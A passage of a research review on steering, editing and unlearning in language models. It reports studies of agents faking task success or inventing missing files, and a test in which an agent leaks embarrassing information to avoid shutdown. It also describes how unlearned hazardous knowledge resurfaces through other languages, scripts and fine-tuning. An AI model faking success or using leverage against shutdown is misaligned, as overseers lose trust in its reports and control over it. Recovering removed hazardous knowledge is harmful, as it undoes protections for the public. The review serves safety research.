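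Al Zami and colleagues also found that a direction that detects deception well can have little effect when used for steering. They steered Llama toward deception in 27 scenarios that gave it a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. Their role-play direction lowered its disclosure rate from 48 to 20 percent. The direction from an ordinary deception probe lowered it by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, although that probe had an AUROC of 0.971 on a separate set of lies. The steered replies took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the role-play direction may have changed the model's style more than its honesty.

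The best evidence on steering spontaneous deception in agents comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or pretend to have succeeded, perhaps by inventing the file. A detector predicted which it would do from its activations beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.894. The detector did about as well without the last seven steps before the agent did either. It was close to chance at the start of a task, so the signal seems to develop as the agent works.

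The researchers then steered only the runs that the detector flagged. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 (56 percent) became honest. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest became deceptive. Across the whole test, the share of honest runs rose from 50 to 71.6 percent. The detector and the steering direction both came from the five kinds of task used in the test, so the experiment does not show whether either would work when an agent has a different reason to deceive.

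## Editing and unlearning: how far the removal of knowledge reaches

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model would protect people even when the model fails to refuse, because it can't reveal what it no longer knows, however a user words the request. In practice, a model that seems to have lost a fact often still gives it when someone asks in another format or language. Removal may also erase related facts that the developers wanted to keep.

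### Storing a fact and stating it

A language model recalls a fact in at least two stages. Suppose someone asks which sport LeBron James plays. Certain MLP blocks detect the name and add stored information about him, including his sport, to the residual stream. Other parts of the model then pick out the sport and turn it into the next word of the reply. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) calls these stages fact lookup and attribute extraction.

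The lookup stage holds the information specific to LeBron James, while the model also uses the extraction stage to name other athletes' sports. Changing the lookup stage should therefore change the answer in every phrasing and language, because they all depend on the same stored information. If the extraction stage is changed instead, the fact will survive in any other route the model has to the answer, perhaps one it uses for multiple-choice questions. If the model has no other route, it will lose the sports of other athletes too.

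These predictions assume that the model stores each fact once. If it had separate copies for English and Hindi, erasing the English copy would leave the Hindi answer intact. An intervention on English extraction might have the same result. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the answers alone, so they also need to check whether the information is still inside the model.

### Editing the lookup stage

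Guo and colleagues compared the two targets in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained each model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer, and selected the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. For comparison, they selected parts by their effect on the model's answer, using attribution patching and the noise-and-restore method behind ROME. These methods mostly selected parts in the extraction stage. They then trained the same number of weights in each case to give the new answers while preserving other facts and performance on ordinary text.

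The choice of target mattered most when the question took a new form. During training, the model had to complete a sentence about the athlete. Only edits to the lookup stage carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful extent. Guo and colleagues report that the accuracy of these edits exceeded that of the others by more than 40 percent.

Edits to the lookup stage were also harder to reverse. The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in parts chosen for their effect on the answer recovered as much as 63 percent of what they had forgotten, compared with only about 20 percent for models edited at the lookup stage. This may be because the edits to parts chosen for their effect left the information in the early layers, where probes could still read the true sport almost perfectly.

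These advantages did not appear in every test. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, most targets worked about equally well, perhaps because one general rule could replace "basketball" with "golf". On a more varied collection of facts, edits to the lookup stage carried over better to paraphrases and caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts that should have stayed the same. But the models could not relearn these varied facts whichever parts the researchers had edited, so only the experiment with athletes shows greater resistance to relearning. Others had questioned whether locating a fact helps to edit it, and these results suggest that the answer depends partly on how researchers locate it.

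### How forgetting one fact damages others

Training a model to forget a fact can damage other knowledge because many changes would make the unwanted answer less likely. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives the example "The capital of France is Paris". "Paris" could become less likely because the model forgets this fact, but also because it forgets what "capital" means or that an answer should follow the word "is".

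The mathematics of training shows how the damage spreads. For a single token, ordinary gradient descent changes a layer's weight matrix by

ΔW = −η g aᵀ,

where a is the activation entering the layer, g is the gradient at its output, and η is the step size. The similarity between the updates for two facts is then

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂).

If two facts produce activations with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and gradients with a similarity of 0.8, their updates have a similarity of 0.72. An update that weakens one fact therefore tends to weaken others that produce similar activations and gradients. Much of what a model represents when it reads "The capital of France is" also applies to "The capital of Spain is".

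By this measure, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned, 84 percent as strongly, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It affected some unrelated facts too, but not incorrect statements. The 84 percent is a comparison of weight updates, not how often the model gave the wrong capital of Spain.

Sondej and Yang argue that this damage also makes unlearning easy to reverse. The general representations that unlearning disrupts appear in other texts on the same subject, so fine-tuning on those texts repairs the representations and brings back the fact that seemed forgotten. In 50 experiments, later fine-tuning did not reverse forgetting that occurred before the model's error on other text had risen by 0.1 percent, but it could usually reverse forgetting that occurred after that point. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for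 other models or methods.

To address this, they remove what many texts have in common before calculating each update. They project out the average activation and the 24 directions along which activations vary most, then do the same for the gradients with 36 directions. What remains should be more specific to the target fact. They tested this on hazardous questions about biology and cybersecurity in Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on other facts from the same subjects. Measured after this attack, the new method had lowered accuracy more than 30 times as much as the better of two earlier methods, while doing about a thirtieth as much damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text.

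Making a model forget one fact can damage its knowledge of similar facts, and tests of general ability can miss this damage. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, therefore paired each fact to forget with a similar fact to keep. For instance, a model might have to forget a fact about Hurricane Helene but keep the corresponding fact about Hurricane Milton, another major Atlantic storm of 2024. They tested six unlearning methods in Llama-3.1-8B and found that a model could almost match its original score on a general benchmark while losing much of its knowledge of the similar facts.

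### Does forgetting carry over to other languages?

The main test of how far removal reaches is whether it carries over from one language to others, as it was for refusal. Most studies translate TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about all the authors, then train it to forget some. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers know exactly when and in what language the model learned each fact.

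In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter Aya model facts in ten languages, then removed those about two authors using one language at a time. Forgetting mostly stayed within that language, with some transfer between closely related or widely used languages such as English and French. The pattern was similar across three unlearning methods, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. Similar syntax was the best predictor of whether forgetting transferred between two languages.

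Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, instead taught each model the facts in a single language, then trained it, in either that language or another, to say that it did not know the answers. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B scored, out of 100, when asked about the forgotten authors in the language in which it had learned the facts.

| Facts taught in | Score before | Change after unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
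|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English more than halved the score for facts taught in Turkish, even though the model had scored only 11 on those facts in English. The unlearning must have affected something that the Turkish answers depended on. Another test supports this: a model taught in English scored only 11 on German questions, but its score rose by 61 points when Xiang and colleagues told it to answer them in English. The model could find the fact from a German question but could not state it in German.

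Unlearning mainly changed the late layers, where a model turns its internal representations into words of a particular language, and hardly changed the early and middle layers. Xiang and colleagues computed a steering direction from authors that the model was supposed to remember. Using it to counteract the unlearning restored about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in a Gemma model. They tuned the steering strength on the forgotten questions themselves, so these figures estimate the most an attacker could recover. Still, the results suggest that unlearning suppressed retrieval of the facts more than it erased them.

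Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found much clearer transfer with UNLEARN, a method they had developed. It finds the directions in weight space that encode the target facts, separates out those needed for other tasks, and removes the rest by projection. They counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.1. After unlearning in English, UNLEARN was the only one of seven methods to pass in Spanish, with p-values between 0.197 and 0.248 in three multilingual models. The models' general scores in Spanish fell by about 14 to 19 percent.

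Lizzo and Heck then divided the directions for each fact into those shared by all the languages and those specific to one. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the fact in every language, while removing one language's directions had almost no effect outside that language. Recalling a fact in a given language therefore seems to need both a shared part, which resembles storage, and a part specific to that language, which resembles retrieval.

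### Testing 174 combinations of language and script

The largest of these tests covers many languages that the others omit. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught facts to models from three families in 27 languages, one language at a time. They used three methods to make the models unlearn the facts in the same language, then asked about them in up to 174 combinations of language and script.

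To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each one when it had removed about 95 percent of the model's access to the facts in the trained language. They measured removal as

removal = 1 − (p_unlearned − p_never) / (p_taught − p_never),

where each p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and "never" refers to a model that had not learned those facts. If the probability is 0.9 in the taught model, 0.1 in the model that never learned the facts and 0.3 after unlearning, removal is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 percent.

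| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the trained language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with the question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

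After a model unlearned knowledge in one combination of question and answer language, fewer than 20 percent of the other combinations showed equally complete forgetting. Forgetting carried over well when only the question's language changed, but for SimNPO and RMU it weakened when the answer's language changed too. This fits evidence from Xiang and colleagues that unlearning acts mainly where a model produces its answer.

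A fact unlearned in one script can remain accessible in another. Skow and colleagues applied unlearning to the answers to Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. For one question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but when the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Phrasing had a smaller effect. After unlearning in English, one author's name had a probability of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was a question with the details in a different order.

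### Why the studies disagree

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. UNLEARN removes directions that several languages share, while the training that Xiang and colleagues used mostly changed how models produced answers. But method can't explain all of it, since Farashah and colleagues found similar patterns with three methods.

Apparent transfer can also be damage to the model. GradDiff's removal of 110.5 percent means the correct answers became less likely than in a model that had never learned them. In Lizzo and Heck's experiments, using GradDiff to unlearn facts in English lowered Llama 3's general score in Spanish from 0.59 to 0.05, and the model still failed their test of forgetting. A model that has lost most of its Spanish will give a low probability to almost any correct Spanish answer, so a benchmark that measures only this probability would count the damage as successful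 forgetting.

How a model learned the facts may matter too. Farashah and colleagues taught the same facts in ten languages, which could have given the model a separate way to state them in each. Xiang and colleagues taught them in one, so answers in other languages had to rely on whatever the languages shared. Both studies removed facts about only two authors, whereas Lizzo and Heck, and Skow and colleagues, removed facts about 10 percent of the authors. Removing more facts might lead training to change the model more broadly. All of these studies added the facts to a finished model, and knowledge from a model's original training may respond differently to removal.

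Differences between languages account for more of the variation. Xiang and colleagues found that forgetting generally transferred best between languages that shared a script and a family. Languages that were common in the original training data also tended to transfer forgetting better to others. Lizzo and Heck found no successful transfer between English and Spanish in Llama 2 and Mistral, which were not designed to be multilingual. They found better transfer in newer multilingual models than in older ones. In the largest benchmark, most of the languages in which facts meant to be forgotten survived best were rare in training data, but Russian and Chinese were also among them.

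Shao and colleagues tried to make models forget some facts in every language and others in only one. Forgetting did not fully transfer across languages when it was meant to, and it spread to other languages when it was meant to stay in one. Whether more sharing between languages is desirable therefore depends on whether a developer wants to remove a fact from every language or only one.

Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language, the obvious way to block the remaining access to the removed facts, did more damage to retained facts and to the model's ability to write in many languages. They therefore tried to choose the three languages out of six from which unlearning would best carry over to the other three. They selected languages in which a harmless question and its translation have similar internal representations. On two new sets of authors, this left 7.8 to 27.3 percent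 less access in the untrained languages than the average of all possible choices. The three languages that worked best individually did not necessarily make the best set, perhaps because they affected the same parts of the model.

### Harmful and benign uses of the same knowledge

Dual-use knowledge poses a different problem because the developer wants to block some uses of a concept and preserve others. Someone defending a network needs to understand many of the techniques an attacker uses. If both uses depend on the same representations, removing knowledge that could help attackers may also make the model less useful to defenders.

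Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a test from 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign answers about 68 concepts, including encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. They trained models on both halves of each pair, then used four methods to remove the harmful half. A language model scored the results for harm and helpfulness, and the researchers defined separation as

separation = helpfulness on benign requests − harm on harmful requests.

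The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two rows are for models that started from the original and never learned the harmful answers.

| Training | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Harmful and benign answers | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
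| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign answers and refusals only | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, combined here with training on the benign answers as in GradDiff, removed most of the harm by making the model unhelpful. RMU had the best balance, but its separation was only half that of the model trained on the benign answers alone. In the Qwen2.5 family, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. SimNPO, however, did not improve between 7 and 32 billion.

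Which concepts were easiest to separate depended more on the model than on the method. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, all four methods separated anonymity and social media well but did badly on robotics and surveillance. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the methods in Qwen, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. We would expect this if each model shares representations between harmful and benign uses in its own way, but the evidence is indirect because Kale and Harris did not measure the representations. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so differences in style could also have made the answers easier to separate.

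### Protecting the benign side of the boundary

Developers could try to prevent spillover by protecting the directions that benign answers use. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, collected activations from the benign requests in ConceptGuard and found the directions V that accounted for 95 percent of their total squared size. The method then restricts the weight update ΔW to directions at right angles to these:

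W′ = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

The last factor projects the protected directions out of each activation before the update acts on it. If an activation lies entirely within those directions, the layer's output does not change. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 5 percent or benign requests unlike those in the sample.

The protected directions took up an average of only 8 percent of the dimensions in the layers that Ronchetti altered. This leaves most dimensions free for an update, but doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge lies in them. If harmful and benign uses depend on the same few directions, protecting those directions preserves the harmful uses too.

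The results support this concern. The main version of the method trained each model to give a low probability to hazardous text about cybersecurity. It reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, and the model still answered all the benign ones. In Gemma-3-4B, the share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. SmolLM3-3B, which seldom refused anything before the training, still answered almost every harmful request. The method seems to strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, which it can do without removing knowledge.

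Multiple-choice tests support this reading. Qwen's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 49.3 to 48.0 percent, and Gemma and SmolLM each lost less than a percentage point. Only Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy fell sharply, from 38.4 to 28.1 percent (guessing would score 25 percent), but its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell too, from 52.4 to 32.3 percent. Across all the versions Ronchetti tried, large losses of hazardous knowledge came with losses of general knowledge. This agrees with earlier pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues, which could not separate factual knowledge from the ability to produce harmful answers.

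Even the effect on refusal depended on context. In a separate test, Qwen answered 1.5 percent of harmful requests after unlearning, but 15.8 percent when one benign question and answer came first. Fine-tuning on hazardous text for 100 steps did not restore its multiple-choice accuracy, but unlearning had lowered that accuracy by only about one percentage point, so there was little to restore. The perfect score on benign requests measures only whether the model complied, not whether its answers remained good.

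Sondej and Yang had much more success than Ronchetti in removing hazardous knowledge from multiple-choice answers. This may be because the methods act on different parts of the model. Sondej and Yang's method changes MLP blocks, and worked best when it disrupted the output of layers 6 to 12 of 32, whereas Ronchetti changed the output of attention heads in the last quarter of each model. This fits the distinction between looking up a fact and stating it. But the two studies used different models and training objectives, and Sondej and Yang measured side effects on Wikipedia text, which is weak evidence of how their method affects benign expertise in biology or cybersecurity. Testing it on ConceptGuard's pairs would show whether it avoids the damage that Ronchetti found.

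### Building separation in during training

Developers could also try to separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge from the start. The simplest way is to filter hazardous documents out of the *pretraining* data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. If the model never learns the hazardous knowledge, developers don't have to suppress it, and an attacker would have to teach it to the model from scratch. But Kale and Harris point out that filtering out a dual-use concept would also remove its benign uses. Developers also have limited control over what enters a model through web text or fine-tuning by others.

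*Gradient routing* keeps the hazardous documents but controls which weights learn from them. An ordinary training step changes all the weights w according to the gradient of the loss L. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask m:

w ← w − η(m ⊙ ∇L),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a document labeled hazardous, m is 1 for a set of weights reserved for such material and 0 for the rest, so the document changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer deletes them. *Selective gradient masking* is a variant of this approach.

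Routing may work better than filtering when some documents are unlabeled. A missed document trains the whole model under either approach, but with routing, the reserved weights may already predict its contents well, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. However, the developer has to train the model with this design from the beginning, and some of the model's capacity goes to weights that will later be deleted. Deleting them also removes any useful knowledge they contain.

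The ConceptGuard models trained only on benign answers give some idea of how much separation is possible. They reached 0.62 in Llama and 0.56 in the smallest Qwen model, about twice the best results from unlearning. However, Kale and Harris filtered only the fine-tuning data. The models had already learned about computer security and chemistry in pretraining, and the original Llama scored only 0.08 for harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn benign uses without becoming more likely to help with harmful ones, but not that it lacks the knowledge to do harm.

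A stricter test would measure how quickly a model relearns the hazardous material. If routing has confined that material to the deleted weights, relearning it should take as much training as teaching it to a model that had never seen the documents. Faster relearning would mean that some of the material remained in the other weights. A model that passed this test might still be of little use for defending a network if the defense depended on the same facts as the attack.

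## Steering: when one push moves several behaviors

Steering often has side effects, and they are easier to study than those of editing or unlearning because a developer can turn steering up, down or off while a model runs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of about 50 steering directions on each of three open models, with another model scoring the replies on 67 behaviors. Between 33 and 50 percent of the direction-behavior pairs tested showed a significant side effect. A typical side effect changed a behavior's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

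### Why a push spills over

Pushing a model's activations along one direction also moves them along any other direction that is not at right angles to the first. If the directions a and b for two behaviors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing the activations 10 units along a also moves them 5 units along b.

Later layers determine whether those 5 units change the model's behavior. Suppose the behavior b represents appears only when the activation along b exceeds 8. If a prompt produces a value of 1, the push raises it to 6 and the behavior doesn't appear, but if a prompt produces a value of 4, the push raises it to 9 and the behavior does. The same vector can therefore have a side effect on some prompts and none on others.

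In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60. Steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless, though the effect on nervousness was larger.

One remedy is to project b out of a before steering. The resulting vector is at right angles to b but no longer points exactly along a. If the cosine between a and b is c, a push of the same size along the new vector moves the activations √(1 − c²) times as far along a. This is 87 percent of the original distance when c is 0.5 and 44 percent when c is 0.9. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all its personality directions to be at right angles to each other made steering much weaker, so its method separates only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

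The angle between two directions can also vary by layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), directions for the same two attributes were almost at right angles in some layers and strongly opposed in others. Pushing at another layer may therefore change the side effects without removing them.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Spillover has several possible causes, and each calls for a different test. The directions for two behaviors may overlap. Two distinct directions may feed the same mechanism later in the model. Or the vector may capture more than the intended behavior, because the examples researchers used to extract it also differed in other ways.

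| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Project the other behavior's direction out of the vector and steer again | The side effect disappears and the intended effect remains |
| One later mechanism | Find the later parts that carry both effects and hold them at their unsteered values | Both effects disappear |
| Contaminated data | Extract the vector from cleaner examples, or subtract a vector that captures only the unwanted difference | The side effect disappears and the intended effect remains |

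Overlap in the model and contamination in the examples can occur together. If the examples of warmth are also flattering, the warmth vector will point partly toward sycophancy. Projecting out sycophancy will reduce the side effect whether the model or the data caused it, so telling the two causes apart requires a vector built from examples that are warm but not flattering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that some examples written to show one of these two traits also showed the other. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced interference between traits but did not eliminate it.

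Overlap does not explain all spillover. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) projected the direction for an untargeted behavior out of a steering vector at every layer, but the vector still produced both the targeted behavior and the untargeted one. However, this test removes only one direction for the untargeted behavior, which may have several.

Side effects are also often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, Ong and colleagues found that 18 to 26 percent did so in opposite ways. In the smaller of their two Gemma models, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot explain this pattern, and later layers must contribute to it.

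The best evidence that distinct directions can act through one mechanism comes from work on refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors extracted in three ways. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet any two of the circuits carrying their effects shared about 90 percent of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while a random circuit twice as large carried less than 10 percent. However, all these vectors targeted the same behavior. Repeating the experiment with vectors for two different behaviors would show whether shared circuitry also explains their side effects.

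Contamination can also account for much of a vector's intended effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) extracted one risk-taking vector from task instructions and another from the model's own choices, then removed 12 directions for shortcuts, such as cues about quantity. The instruction vector kept 32 percent of its effect on behavior, and the choice vector kept 74 percent.

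### Five traits and one tendency to act

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to control five traits separately in an agent with 35 billion parameters: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted the probe into a steering vector. The agent then worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

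Yap measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread:

d = (steered average − unsteered average) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations with and without steering. The unsteered agent asked the user for help an average of 1.04 times per scenario, with a standard deviation of 1.65. Under autonomy steering, the average fell to 0.12 and the standard deviation to 0.33. The difference is −0.92 and the typical spread is 1.19, so d is about −0.77. Researchers conventionally describe a d of 0.8 in either direction as large.

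The table shows each vector's effect at the same steering multiplier. "Autonomy" means completing a scenario without asking the user anything, "persistence" is the number of turns the agent took, and "risk" is the share of its tool calls that ran code or wrote files.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
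| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The persistence and risk vectors had a much larger effect on autonomy than on their own targets, and the persistence vector made the agent less persistent. No vector affected its own target more than everything else. Yap concludes that all five act mainly on one "agency axis", a tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

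The vectors probably don't overlap enough to explain their shared effects, because no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. Most acted at different layers, which makes their angles hard to compare, but the tool-use and risk vectors shared a layer and had a similarity of −0.065. Yap suggests that several distinct interventions lead to the same behavior, as they would if they acted on one later mechanism.

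Contaminated data could also have contributed. Yap's definition of persistence included reluctance to escalate a problem, and an agent reluctant to escalate will ask the user less often. The probe may therefore have learned something about autonomy from the persistence examples.

The autonomy measure also inflates the result, because an agent that does nothing counts as autonomous. The identical values of 1.29 look like a ceiling, since d would be 1.29 if the unsteered agent had asked for help in 23 of the 50 scenarios and the steered agent in none. Neither vector significantly increased the number of other tool calls. At the best setting Yap found for the risk vector, 70 percent of scenarios contained no tool calls, up from 38 percent without steering, so the agent may have stopped asking for help because it was doing less overall.

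The deference vector is another reason to doubt that there is a clean agency axis. Yap extracted it from prompts meant to bring out deference, but adding it made the agent defer less. Perhaps any large enough push reduces this agent's requests for help, which made up 78 percent of its tool calls without steering. Steering with random vectors of the same size would test this, but none of the steered conditions used them.

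The autonomy and tool-use vectors provide better evidence for a shared tendency, since both significantly increased other tool calls. Both seem to affect whether the agent acts, but they led to different kinds of action. With autonomy steering, 48 percent of the agent's calls ran code and 44 percent searched the web. With a stronger push along the tool-use vector, 88 percent were web searches.

### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

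Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can add a vector at one layer and subtract it at a later one. This removes the vector but keeps whatever the layers in between computed from it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses this method to test whether steering quickly puts a model into a new internal state that then sustains itself.

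Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lists of worked examples for simple tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding a vector extracted from correct examples pushed the models back toward the right answers. In all 14 cases where this clearly worked, subtracting the vector at a later layer eliminated the task-specific effect, unless they did so late in the model. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama.

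The later layers therefore seem to keep responding to the vector itself. If so, a vector added at an early layer passes through many later ones, and any of them might respond in a way the developer did not intend.

In the two cases that Shih and colleagues studied most closely, the push was also 77 times as large in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama, as the natural difference between prompts with correct and shuffled examples. At the natural size, it had almost no effect.

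They then compared each vector with others of the same size. The table gives each vector's effect as a share of the effect of copying activations from the correct prompt into every later layer.

| Vector added | Qwen, changing verbs to the past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| From the same task | 54% | 82% |
| From a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Random | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the vector from the right task worked, but in Qwen a vector from the wrong task worked at least as well. Steering a behavior successfully therefore doesn't prove that the vector represents the behavior it is named after. Something similar may have happened in Yap's agent. However, the Llama and Qwen results come from short word tasks in only two models, and the researchers chose cases where steering had a strong effect.

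### Carrying a vector to new tasks

A steering vector may also fail at its intended job outside the setting where researchers extracted it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They chose the best layer and strength for each vector on such questions, then used the vectors to steer two models as they summarized documents and wrote emails.

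Many styles became much weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models. The tweet-style vector was among the least effective on the original questions but became much stronger in the new tasks, perhaps because a summary is already closer to a tweet. Every method of combining vectors, tested with up to four, weakened each style considerably as more were added.

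Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors partly capture the task they were extracted from. But the new tasks may instead leave less room for style. Extracting new vectors from summaries and emails would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison is also imprecise because different models, using different scales, scored the styles on the original questions and in the new tasks.

Some kinds of behavior are easier to steer than others, even in a familiar setting. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering Llama-3.1-8B with prompting it, that is, telling it how to act, for 50 behaviors. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and for misaligned behaviors such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1),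 and also lower, by a smaller margin, for stock characters such as pirates.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. This would explain why steering can make a model more deceptive but not more like Marie Curie. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that exaggeration and impoliteness were among the easiest of 53 traits to increase in one model, while respectfulness hardly changed. A chat model is already respectful, so it has little room to become more so.

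In Bas and Novak's tests, steering greatly reduced the general quality of replies. It lowered average relevance to 44.0 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and lowered coherence from about 88 to 49.3. These averages may include steering that was much too strong, since both scores fell steadily as the researchers increased the strength from 1 to 20.

### What a steering defense costs

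In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) measured the side effects of a steering defense more thoroughly than most papers do. They had Claude write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. They made a control set the same way from a handbook about careful work that doesn't discuss values. They then trained steering vectors that helped a small Qwen model predict each set.

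The strength of their push depends on the model's current activations:

h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v,

where v is the steering vector, and the learned weights w and number b act as a gate. If w · h + b is negative, the gate is closed and nothing changes. Finally, they subtracted the control push from the constitutional one, hoping to cancel whatever came from the style and format of the documents.

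The table gives the change in percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs for the trained vectors. For comparison, it includes an ordinary refusal direction without a gate.

| Measure | Refusal direction | Control | Constitution | Constitution minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | +10.1 | −1.5 | +20.1 | +20.8 |
| Knowledge | −0.5 | −4.7 | −4.1 | −2.9 |
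| Mathematics | −0.1 | −1.7 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| Coding | −1.9 | −8.4 | −10.5 | −7.7 |
| Tool use | −0.9 | −33.4 | −28.6 | −13.1 |

The control vectors reduced accuracy on tool use by 33.4 points even though they contained no lesson about values. Most of the damage from the constitutional vectors therefore probably came from something the two sets of documents had in common. Subtracting the control vectors cut that damage by more than half, which is strong evidence of contamination.

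Subtraction did not help with harmless requests. The increase in refusals on this test also ranged from 11 to 32 points across training runs, so a developer could not rely on the average. The refusal direction damaged ordinary abilities much less, but it was less effective against attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

Although the training data for the constitutional vectors contained no harmful requests, subtracting the vectors almost eliminated a test behavior in which an agent leaked embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid shutdown. The unsteered model did this 39.3 percent of the time. But the control vectors also lowered the rate, by an average of 24 percentage points. Part of the apparent improvement in values may therefore be a loss of ability, since an agent that has trouble using tools may also have trouble sending an incriminating email.

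### Shared dispositions and better tools

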